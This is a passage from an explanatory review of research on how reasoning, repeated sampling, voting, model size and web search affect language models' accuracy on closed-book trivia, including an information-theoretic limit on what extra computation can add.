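The researchers used a language model to extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. They removed any that repeated the question or linked the answer to it, then gave Flash the remaining list with reasoning switched off. The list alone recovered most of the gain in coverage. It worked even better when reasoning was switched on and the list replaced the original reasoning. On EntityQuestions, this matched full reasoning with far less text. Filler of about the same length did considerably worse, whether reasoning was on or off. In the Nepal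 example, Flash found Birendra when given the list, but named the seventh king when given filler.

The list could still mention the right answer in another context, giving the model a candidate to choose. To check this, the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The gain shrank but was still well above the gain from filler, so related facts help even when they don't name the answer.

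### Errors in the reasoning

A model may also recall false facts. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use a search engine to check the facts extracted from all 100 reasoning samples for each question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the samples with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

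Hard questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, so these gaps overstate the harm. The researchers therefore compared samples for the same question, plotting the success rate of those with false facts against that of those without. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would suggest that false facts made no difference. This is weak evidence of harm, because random variation in the success rates would flatten the line even if false facts did none. The researchers also told the search model to call a fact false if it found no evidence either way, and they checked only 20 of its verdicts by hand.

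The last two rows of the table on filler are better evidence because they compare samples for the same questions. Keeping only the samples whose recalled facts were all correct raised accuracy by 1.1 points on SimpleQA Verified and 1.4 on EntityQuestions, compared with keeping every sample that recalled facts. In total, selection raised accuracy by about 3 points. But selection used a search engine, so it was no longer closed-book.

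### Making the reasoning longer

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested whether 14 models recall more when they reason for longer. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They answered 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from the closed-book part of the FACTS Leaderboard, and all 824 from FRAMES. FRAMES questions, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died, combine several facts.

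Some models have a setting for reasoning effort, and others accept a token limit. To keep most of the open models reasoning, the researchers added "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop. They told most models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't get this instruction because it made them decline more than 80% of the questions.

Longer reasoning hardly changed accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy was almost the same on all three benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 points from nearly three times as much reasoning. GPT-5 improved by 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but no further at high effort.

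The two Gemini models improved more. On SimpleQA, their accuracy rose by over 6 points as the reasoning limit went from 256 to 1,024 tokens, then levelled off at 2,048. Zhao and colleagues found that the lowest limits often cut the reasoning short, so the first increases let the models finish.

### Why switching it on helps

These results are compatible with *Thinking to Recall*, which mainly compared reasoning with no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues made the same comparison for six models and also found that reasoning often helped. The table shows their results on SimpleQA. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, give the share of attempted answers that were right.

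| Model | Right, off | Right, on | Wrong, off | Wrong, on | Attempts right, off | Attempts right, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% | 45% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% | 15% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% | 5% | 10% |
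| Qwen3 14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 48.6% | 33.1% | 8% | 9% |

GPT-5 doubled its accuracy with fewer than 500 reasoning tokens on average. The other models wrote about 190 to 620. Most of the benefit therefore comes early in the reasoning, which fits the finding that filler stops helping after about 2,000 tokens.

Much of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain from reasoning may come from answering more often. It attempted 42% of the questions without reasoning and 71% with it, and was right on about 30% of its attempts in both cases. Reasoning may still have helped it answer correctly, since the extra questions it attempted were probably harder.

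Reasoning did not improve the two Qwen3 models' scores on SimpleQA, though it raised the same models' scores on TriviaQA by about 4 points in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Small models have probably never stored most of SimpleQA's obscure facts, so reasoning can recover few of them. Both models also attempted fewer questions when they reasoned. The 8-billion-parameter model attempted 81% of the questions without reasoning but only 33% with it, which would have lost it some right answers.

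Training can improve recall with almost no extra reasoning. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions to train the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, rewarding it only for its final answers. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, while the average reasoning length grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. On questions that only the trained model answered correctly, it often just named the right answer earlier. Its SimpleQA score rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, too small a change to distinguish from chance. As with the Qwen3 models, better use of memory made little difference on the most obscure facts.

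Ma and Hewitt also measured how far models' scores fell when they were forced to skip their reasoning. On TriviaQA, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model fell from 55.1% to 41.4%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell only from 12.7% to 11.8%. This suggests that reasoning doesn't always help the smallest models most. But the two models were trained differently, and a model trained to always reason may do unusually badly when it can't.

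### More reasoning, more wrong answers

Longer reasoning often made models answer questions they would otherwise have declined. Zhao and colleagues counted wrong answers as a share of all questions, which they call the hallucination ratio. On SimpleQA, this ratio rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for GPT-OSS as their reasoning became more than eight times as long. For GPT-OSS, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low reasoning effort.

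In one example, the researchers asked GPT-OSS when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AI society AAAI. At low reasoning effort, it went through several possible years and answered that it didn't know. At high effort, it suggested 2005, cited a supposedly remembered list of fellows that included him, and gave 2005 as its answer. The correct year is 1993.

Zhao and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, in which the model makes up support for its first guess. They also report that on SimpleQA, the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort, but 17% of the way through at high effort. If the high-effort reasoning was eight times as long, the wrong answer appeared after about three times as many tokens, so the lower percentage doesn't mean the model settled on its answer sooner. The repetition of wrong answers in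 the longer reasoning is better evidence for their interpretation.

More reasoning made two models decline to answer more often. At high reasoning effort, Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points, but 93% of the wrong answers that disappeared were replaced by refusals to answer rather than correct answers.

Other research also finds that reasoning can make models worse at declining to answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six reasoning models with versions that had only instruction training. The reasoning models had more trouble recognising questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, and reasoned for at least as long on those as on answerable ones. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that don't exist, reasoning models made things up more than other models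 did. But GPT-OSS made things up less at medium effort than at low effort, the opposite of what one would expect from its SimpleQA results. Its reasoning often ran past the length limit at medium and high effort, so unfinished answers may explain part of the difference.

### Voting over reasoned answers

Zhao and colleagues also tried repeated sampling with reasoning switched on. Five models answered questions from SimpleQA and the FACTS Leaderboard up to 15 times, and a majority vote chose the final answer. As in most of the earlier voting experiments, accuracy barely improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the most, gaining 4 points on SimpleQA with 15 times the computation. Switching on reasoning had raised its accuracy by 9.8 points.

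Voting reduced wrong answers for all five models. GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers was 8 percentage points lower with 15 samples than with one, whereas making its reasoning 11 times as long had raised the rate by more than 15 points on SimpleQA. Most of the reduction from voting again came from declining to answer. When voting removed a wrong answer by Qwen3 8B on SimpleQA, the new response was "I don't know" in 97% of cases. When it removed one by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the new response was correct in 44% of cases on SimpleQA and 67% on the FACTS questions.

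This may be because a model that doesn't know a date gives different dates in different samples, while its refusals all count as the same answer. If six of 15 samples are "I don't know" and no date appears more than three times, the refusal wins the vote, even though most of the samples contain a guess.

Zhao and colleagues measured only the result of the vote, so their experiment doesn't show how often the 15 samples included a right answer.

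### A limit on what computation can add

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to both long reasoning and repeated sampling. They consider facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as an obscure person's birthday. The right answer, A, is equally likely to be any of m candidates. A method may query a trained model, M, any number of times and base each new query on earlier replies. It then produces one final answer, R, using only the full record of queries and replies, T.

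The record can contain information about A only if the model does, and the final answer depends only on the record. Information about A therefore passes from M to T to R, and each step can lose some of it but never add any. If I(A; R) is the number of bits that R carries about A, then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy:

accuracy ≤ (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

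The invented biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment had 67,200 possible birth dates, so log₂ m is about 16. If a model has stored 7 bits about a date, no method can get it right more than half the time. The true maximum can be far below this kind of limit. With no stored information, the limit is 6%, but a blind guess would be right only once in 67,200 tries.

Because of this limit, a model that answers more questions can also give more wrong answers. If accuracy can't exceed 30% and the model answers 80% of the questions, it must answer at least 50% of all the questions incorrectly.

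The proof's limit depends on what the model has stored, not on what it can recall directly, so reasoning may still help. If all 16 bits are in the parameters, the formula allows perfect accuracy. Flat accuracy could mean that the facts are missing or that longer reasoning fails to find them. Both probably occur, since in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* even reasoning did not recover all the facts that models had stored.

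Extra computation can improve accuracy when a model can look up information. On 200 difficult research questions, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% with more computation when it could search a collection of documents. Without search, accuracy stayed the same even with nearly 20 times as much reasoning, and the share of wrong answers rose by over 10 percentage points.

The limit applies to a single final answer, so it does not restrict coverage, the share of questions that at least one sample answers correctly. Guessing can raise coverage even when the model has not stored the answer.

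## Is compute better spent on samples or on parameters?

Compute is usually better spent on parameters than on samples when someone needs one final answer to a trivia question. With equal compute, a small model can sometimes match a larger one on coverage, especially if the answers are short or the larger model is dozens of times bigger. But the known ways of choosing among the samples recover too little of that coverage to justify the extra sampling. Giving the small model a search engine helps much more, although one search can cost more than an answer from a large model.

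### Counting operations

A language model uses each parameter for about one multiplication and one addition when it generates a token, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token. A five-token answer takes about 700 billion operations with 70 billion parameters, 80 billion with 8 billion parameters and 10 billion with 1 billion parameters. One answer from the largest of these models therefore takes about as much compute as nine answers from the 8-billion-parameter model or 70 from the smallest.

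In the earlier example with two hypothetical models, the small one needed 55 samples for its coverage to reach the large one's single-attempt accuracy of 0.488. If the large model is 70 times the size, one of its answers takes as much compute as 70 samples from the small model, which bring the small model's coverage to 0.495. If the large model is only nine times the size, the small model gets nine samples and reaches 0.374.

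For a mixture of experts, the rule counts only the active parameters. A dense model with 8 billion parameters can generate fewer than five answers with the compute DeepSeek V3 uses for one, even though DeepSeek V3 has 84 times as many parameters in total. The number of facts a model can store depends mainly on its total parameters, so a mixture of experts can draw on a large store of facts with relatively little compute, provided the hardware has enough memory to hold the model.

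### Sharing the prompt

A model also has to process the question, but it can do this once for all the samples. Brown and colleagues counted the prompt only once when they compared Llama 3 models at equal compute. Suppose the question has Q tokens and each answer has A. Then k samples from a model with N parameters take about 2N(Q + kA) operations, and one answer from a model r times as large takes 2rN(Q + A). The two costs are equal when

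k = r + (r − 1) Q/A

The small model can therefore generate more samples with the same compute when the question is long compared with the answer. The table shows how many samples it can generate with the compute a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one answer.

| Length of question and answer | Samples from 8 billion parameters | Samples from 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the question | 9 | 70 |
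| 20-token question, 5-token answer | 40 | 346 |
| 150-token prompt with examples, 5-token answer | 241 | 2,140 |
| 20-token question, 400 tokens of reasoning and answer | 9 | 73 |

Short trivia answers suit repeated sampling well by this measure. With 40 samples, the small model in the example reaches a coverage of 0.474, just below the large model's 0.488. If the large model has nine times as many parameters, the small model breaks even on compute once the question is about six times as long as the answer.

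On Natural Questions, by the earlier estimate, Qwen2.5 7B needed roughly 16 to 32 samples for its coverage to match the accuracy of one answer from the 72B model. Under the simple rule, the compute for one 72B answer is enough for only ten 7B samples. With the correction, it is enough for 47 if the question is 20 tokens long and each answer is five, so the 7B model's coverage probably matches the 72B model's accuracy at equal compute.

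However, sharing the prompt also reduces the compute the large model needs for extra samples. With the same lengths, a second answer raises its compute by only 20%. In the two-model example, that second answer raises the large model's coverage above what the small model can reach with any number of samples.

### Memory and time

Running a model requires memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic operations. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI introduced an index that compares hardware for running AI on all three.

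To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long each step takes. Its figures for Nvidia's A100 chip, with 4-bit parameters, imply that reading takes about 200 times as long as the arithmetic for one token. The chip can use each reading for many answers at once, so someone with sole use of it could generate 100 short samples in little more time than one. A commercial service saves less time this way because it can already fill the chip with other users' requests.

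Small models can have a bigger advantage in running time than in number of operations. In *The Larger the Better?*, Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024) timed code-writing models on eight A100 chips. The 70-billion-parameter model took 14 times as long as the 7-billion-parameter model, although it needed only about 10 times as many operations.

Adding chips is an inefficient way to speed up a single answer. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2025) found that, on mathematics problems, a 14-billion-parameter model ran only about 1.7 times as fast on four chips as on one. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse on several chips than on one. Independent samples avoid this problem because each chip can run its own copy of a small model.

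Long reasoning reduces the memory advantage of small models. A model stores numbers for every token it has read or written, and in small models these take up a lot of memory relative to the model's size. According to *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters takes up 1.2 GB, but the stored numbers for 32,000 tokens take up 3.5 GB. The 32-billion-parameter version needs only 8 GB for the same number of tokens.

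When Sadhukhan and colleagues counted reads of this memory as well as operations, small models looked much less efficient on competition mathematics. When they counted only operations, drawing many samples from a small model was the most efficient way to reach high coverage. With memory reads included, it was better to increase the model's size to about 14 billion parameters before drawing more samples. In another model series, the threshold was 7 billion.

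These thresholds don't apply to short trivia answers. A hundred five-token answers would add less than 0.1 GB to the smallest Qwen3 model's memory use. If the model reasons for thousands of tokens before each answer, the correction matters and favours larger models.

### Paying for selection

A majority vote takes almost no computation because it only compares short strings, but a judge has to read the question and the candidates. If the judge is the large model, this takes at least as much computation as asking it the question directly. With a 20-token question and 40 five-token candidates, the judge reads 220 tokens, whereas the large model would process only 25 to read the question and answer it directly. Removing repeated candidates reduces the difference, but with four distinct candidates the judge still reads 40 tokens.

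Selection methods that use only the small model take less compute but improve accuracy little. The best one in *Inside-Out* seemed to improve accuracy less than doubling a model's size would. With the same token lengths, its 1,000 samples take about 200 times as many operations as one answer, even if the prompt is processed only once, whereas doubling the size only doubles the operations.

Reasoning also takes more compute than adding parameters for a similar gain on simple questions. For the smaller Qwen3 models, it raised accuracy on TriviaQA about as much as a 40% to 50% increase in size. If the reasoning runs to 400 tokens, it multiplies the number of operations by about 17.

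The case for samples can look stronger when measured in money rather than compute, because prices don't rise in proportion to parameters. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared the accuracy and price of twelve commercially hosted models on medical questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 86.8% right, 1.5 points below the best model, at a seventh of the price. Among the best-value models, accuracy rose by 22 points as the price increased from $0.05 to $0.27 per thousand questions, but by only 1.5 points over the next sevenfold increase.

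At those prices, a user could buy seven answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash for the price of one from the best model. If voting over them gained more than 1.5 points, sampling would be the better buy. A gain that large is possible on multiple-choice questions, where voting over four samples raised Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 4.2 points, but that model started at 68.2% and had more room to improve. The price comparison is also weak evidence about parameters, because the models come from different developers.

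### Small coding models with and without tests

The best-known comparisons at equal compute budgets date from 2024 and use programming and mathematics. Hassid and colleagues compared versions of Code Llama with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on five sets of programming tasks, giving each model the same number of operations or the same running time. A model counted as solving a task if any of its programs passed the task's tests.

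On the two easier sets, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models beat the two larger ones at every budget. On the three harder sets, the 13-billion-parameter model stayed competitive with the largest one or beat it, but the 7-billion-parameter model fell slightly behind as the budget grew. Hassid and colleagues suggest that a model may need a minimum size for tasks of a given difficulty.

They then removed the tests and ranked the 7-billion-parameter model's programs by the average log probability of their tokens, using each of the four models in turn as the ranker. The top-ranked programs were better than the small model's own greedy answers, and larger rankers did better. But for the same running time, a single greedy answer from a larger model consistently beat the best-ranked program from the small one. Trivia is closer to this second experiment, because a user has no test that identifies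 the right answer to a question such as where someone was born.

In the same year, Brown and colleagues compared the prices of commercial models on 300 software repairs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, given five attempts at each repair, completed 29.6% of them for $10.80 in total. With one attempt at each, GPT-4o completed 24.0% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 26.7% for $51. This result also depends on tests that can identify a successful repair.

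### Easy problems, hard problems and heavy use

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) counts training compute as well as inference compute. It compares a small model that used extra inference compute on mathematics problems with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 14 times as much compute to train and to run.

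Training on a token takes about 6N operations, three times as many as generating one. Suppose the larger model has M times as many parameters, both models train on D tokens, and users would need T tokens of single answers over the model's lifetime. For the same total cost, the small model can multiply its inference compute by

M + 3(M − 1) D/T

With M = 14, this factor depends heavily on how much people use the model.

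| Tokens generated per training token (T/D) | Inference compute available to the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

Snell and colleagues compared giving a small model extra inference compute with using a larger model. They sorted problems by how often the small model solved them, using the answer key. Extra inference compute generally worked better on easy and medium problems, or when the model got little use. The larger model was often better on the hardest problems or under heavy use. The small model's gains came from revising its answers or searching through possible solutions, with a trained verifier to help choose among them.

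The hardest trivia questions for a small model are largely those whose answers it has not stored, so the advantage of extra parameters over extra samples should be at least as clear as on hard mathematics. Extra samples can help with facts that the model has stored but seldom recalls. However, trivia has no good equivalent of the verifier that made extra samples useful in mathematics.

### Later comparisons

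*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported a larger advantage for small models in mathematics. With search guided by a scoring model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters got 75.6% on a set of 500 problems, compared with 71.4% for a single answer from Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. The smaller model also used fewer operations, 3.07 × 10¹⁷ compared with 4.25 × 10¹⁷.

The scoring model judged each step of a solution, so it could be used to pick out promising attempts before they reached a final answer. A trivia answer has no steps to score. Several of the scoring models had at least 7 billion parameters, so the small model had help from a larger one. Larger models also benefited from the method, though by less. On the same problems, the method raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 31.6% to 76.4% with 0.5 billion parameters and from 83.8% to 91.8% with 72 billion.

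Larger models may even gain more from each additional sample. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that, on a programming benchmark, a failure measure based on coverage fell more steeply with additional samples for models trained with more compute. By contrast, Brown and colleagues had earlier found that the curves for models from one family had about the same shape.

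The experiment closest to factual questions gave the opposite result from the mathematics one. Wunderlich and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, which tests both knowledge and reasoning. They measured the accuracy of the final answer, without assuming a perfect selector, and counted both arithmetic and memory as compute.

The 8-billion-parameter model was right less than 53% of the time with each of four ways of using more compute: voting over separate answers, revising its own answer, debate among several copies, and a "mixture of agents", in which copies of a model combine one another's answers over several rounds. This was true even when it used more compute than the larger model used for one answer. A single answer from the larger model, with step-by-step reasoning, was right 64.3% of the time. With equal compute, the small model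 was about 13 percentage points behind.

The larger model could not make up for weak candidates either. When 8-billion-parameter models wrote the candidate answers and the 70-billion-parameter model combined them, accuracy was 52.9%. The larger model would have done better answering without the candidates. With the roles reversed, accuracy was 69.6%.

Wunderlich and colleagues compressed both models to 4 bits per parameter, which may have harmed the smaller one more. They also used models that weren't trained for long reasoning. But the 13-point gap is well outside the margin of error of about 3 points, and the result agrees with the evidence from selection on trivia. In mathematics and programming, small models win when an external check can identify good answers, and closed-book trivia has no such check.

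### Choosing a size before training

A developer who has not yet trained a model can also choose its size, and a smaller model can train on more text with the same compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. The Chinchilla rule, from Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, is to use roughly 20 training tokens per parameter to get the best model for a given amount of training compute. The rule does not count the compute needed to run the model afterwards.

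In 2023, Sardana, Doubov and Frankle counted the compute a model uses to generate text as well as the compute used to train it, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. A model with N parameters that generates T tokens over its lifetime uses 2NT operations on top of its training. Training on extra text uses compute only once, while a smaller model saves compute on every answer. Heavy expected use therefore favours a smaller model trained for longer. Developers now routinely train models this way. Google, for example, trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 8 trillion tokens, almost 900 per parameter.

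Sardana and colleagues assumed one answer per request, so their calculation doesn't depend on selecting from samples. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* covers the broader tradeoff between training and inference compute, using estimates that Villalobos and Atkinson published in 2023. They estimate that when answers are easy to check, repeated sampling can reduce training compute by up to a factor of 1,000, but this requires up to a million times as much inference compute. When answers are hard to check, the maximum reduction is a factor of 10, which requires about 28 times as much inference compute.

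Epoch AI also works out how to divide a total compute budget between training and inference. Suppose that cutting training compute by β powers of ten requires α powers of ten more inference compute. Total compute is lowest when a small shift between the two saves as much training compute as it adds inference compute. At that point, β times the training compute equals α times the inference compute, so training should take α/(α + β) of the budget. For repeated sampling with expensive checking, α is 1.45 and β is 1, so training's share is 59%.

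This reasoning holds only while extra samples can substitute for parameters. In *Train Once, Deploy Many*, Epoch AI puts the usual range of this tradeoff at a few powers of ten. If a model never stored a fact, extra samples can't substitute for parameters.

Generating more tokens can also make up for less training compute on difficult science questions. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares models on GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while one trained with 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The model with a tenth of the training compute therefore needed about 14 times as many tokens. These questions reward reasoning, so the same rate is unlikely to hold for questions about obscure dates.

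### Choosing size, text and samples together

Roberts, Cho and colleagues extended the calculation to repeated sampling. They fitted formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, then looked for the combination of model size (N), training tokens (D) and number of samples (k) that gave the best coverage. They set one budget for training, which takes 6ND operations, and another for sampling, which takes 2Nk operations per token, so a model half the size could draw twice as many samples.

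Under both of their formulas, the optimal model is much smaller and trained for much longer than under the Chinchilla rule. They checked this by training 21 more models, and the best small ones had higher coverage than the larger Chinchilla-optimal ones on all eight tasks. On a task that tested simple factual knowledge with 1,000 short questions, a model with 84 million parameters reached 14.6% coverage, while one with 901 million reached 5.8% with the same compute.

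This result is less direct evidence for samples over parameters than it looks, because the small model also trained on more text. With equal training budgets, it trained on about 51 billion tokens and the larger model on only 4.7 billion. That is about five tokens per parameter for the larger model, far fewer than even the Chinchilla rule recommends. Models need many exposures to learn a fact, so some of the small model's lead probably came from the extra text. The small model also drew about 12 samples to the larger model's one.

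The formulas count a question as solved if any sample is right, which assumes that the right sample is always selected. Sadhukhan and colleagues make the same assumption in their experiments on repeated sampling, as does *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) in predicting coverage from a model's parameters and training tokens. A developer who used such a formula to choose a model for trivia would pick one that is too small, because users would not get the right answer to most of the questions counted as solved.

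The tested models are also tiny by current standards, so the recommendation for larger ones, up to a training budget of 10²⁵ operations, is an extrapolation. Longer training may eventually fill a small model's capacity for facts, and a formula fitted to models that hold few facts might not show where that happens.

### Looking the answer up

With a search engine, a small model can answer questions about facts it never stored. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested this on French multiple-choice quiz questions. Search raised the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from 47% to 79%, and of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 51% to 63%. The best score without search, among 30 models with up to 70 billion parameters, was 72%.

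The comparison with the larger models is rough because Mosolova and Seddah compared the probabilities of the four options in the main test, while in the search experiment the models answered a prompt and could use a search tool. They suggest that Qwen gained more because it wrote more useful queries. A small model therefore needs some skill and some knowledge of the subject to benefit from search.

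Gains can be even larger on specialised reference material. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested models on the rules for shipping hazardous cargo. Search raised GPT-5.4 Mini's accuracy from 32.2% to 81.9%, close to what large commercial models achieved without search, but multiplied the cost by 45. On one section of the test, search raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by only 5.6 points and multiplied the cost by 538.

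These multiples are so high because a search costs much more than a model's answer. *Look It Up* (2025) lists search through OpenAI and Anthropic at $10 per thousand calls. In the medical comparison, models on the line of best value cost between $0.05 and just under $2 per thousand questions, so one search costs at least five times as much as an answer from any of them. A local collection of documents avoids the search fee, but someone has to store and update it.

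A small model that searches also has to read the results. If a search returns 2,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about nine times as many operations to read them as a 70-billion-parameter model needs to answer a short question from memory. The extra compute is worthwhile when the larger model would probably get the answer wrong.

Storing earlier results can reduce the cost of search when people repeat questions. Five models in *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) averaged 30.8% on SimpleQA without search. When the researchers reran 500 of its questions through their search system, stored results nearly eliminated the cost of searching and cut the average waiting time by 68%. Storing results helps less with obscure questions, because few people ask the same one.

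Giving a small model more searches than a large one makes the comparison unequal, just as comparing many samples with one answer does. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) tested models on questions that combine facts from several documents. Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters scored 75.3% with unlimited searches and a planning step, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70.2% with one search and 86.1% with two. Accuracy rose reliably up to about three searches, so a stronger model needs only a few to regain its lead.

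A model still needs stored knowledge when it has no internet connection, when a question is too private to send to a search engine, or when the user can't wait for a search. Stored knowledge also helps a model choose search terms and detect when a page is about the wrong person. Search can return outdated or false pages, and models don't always choose well between a document and their stored knowledge.

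A large model's stored knowledge can also save money by reducing the number of searches. Suppose a small model can answer 20% of questions from memory and a large one 60%, and each searches only for the rest. At $10 per thousand searches, the small model spends $8 on search per thousand questions and the large one $4. If the large model's answers cost $2 per thousand, the $4 saved on search more than covers their full price. This saving depends on identifying when a model's memory is reliable, which the classifiers described earlier could help with.
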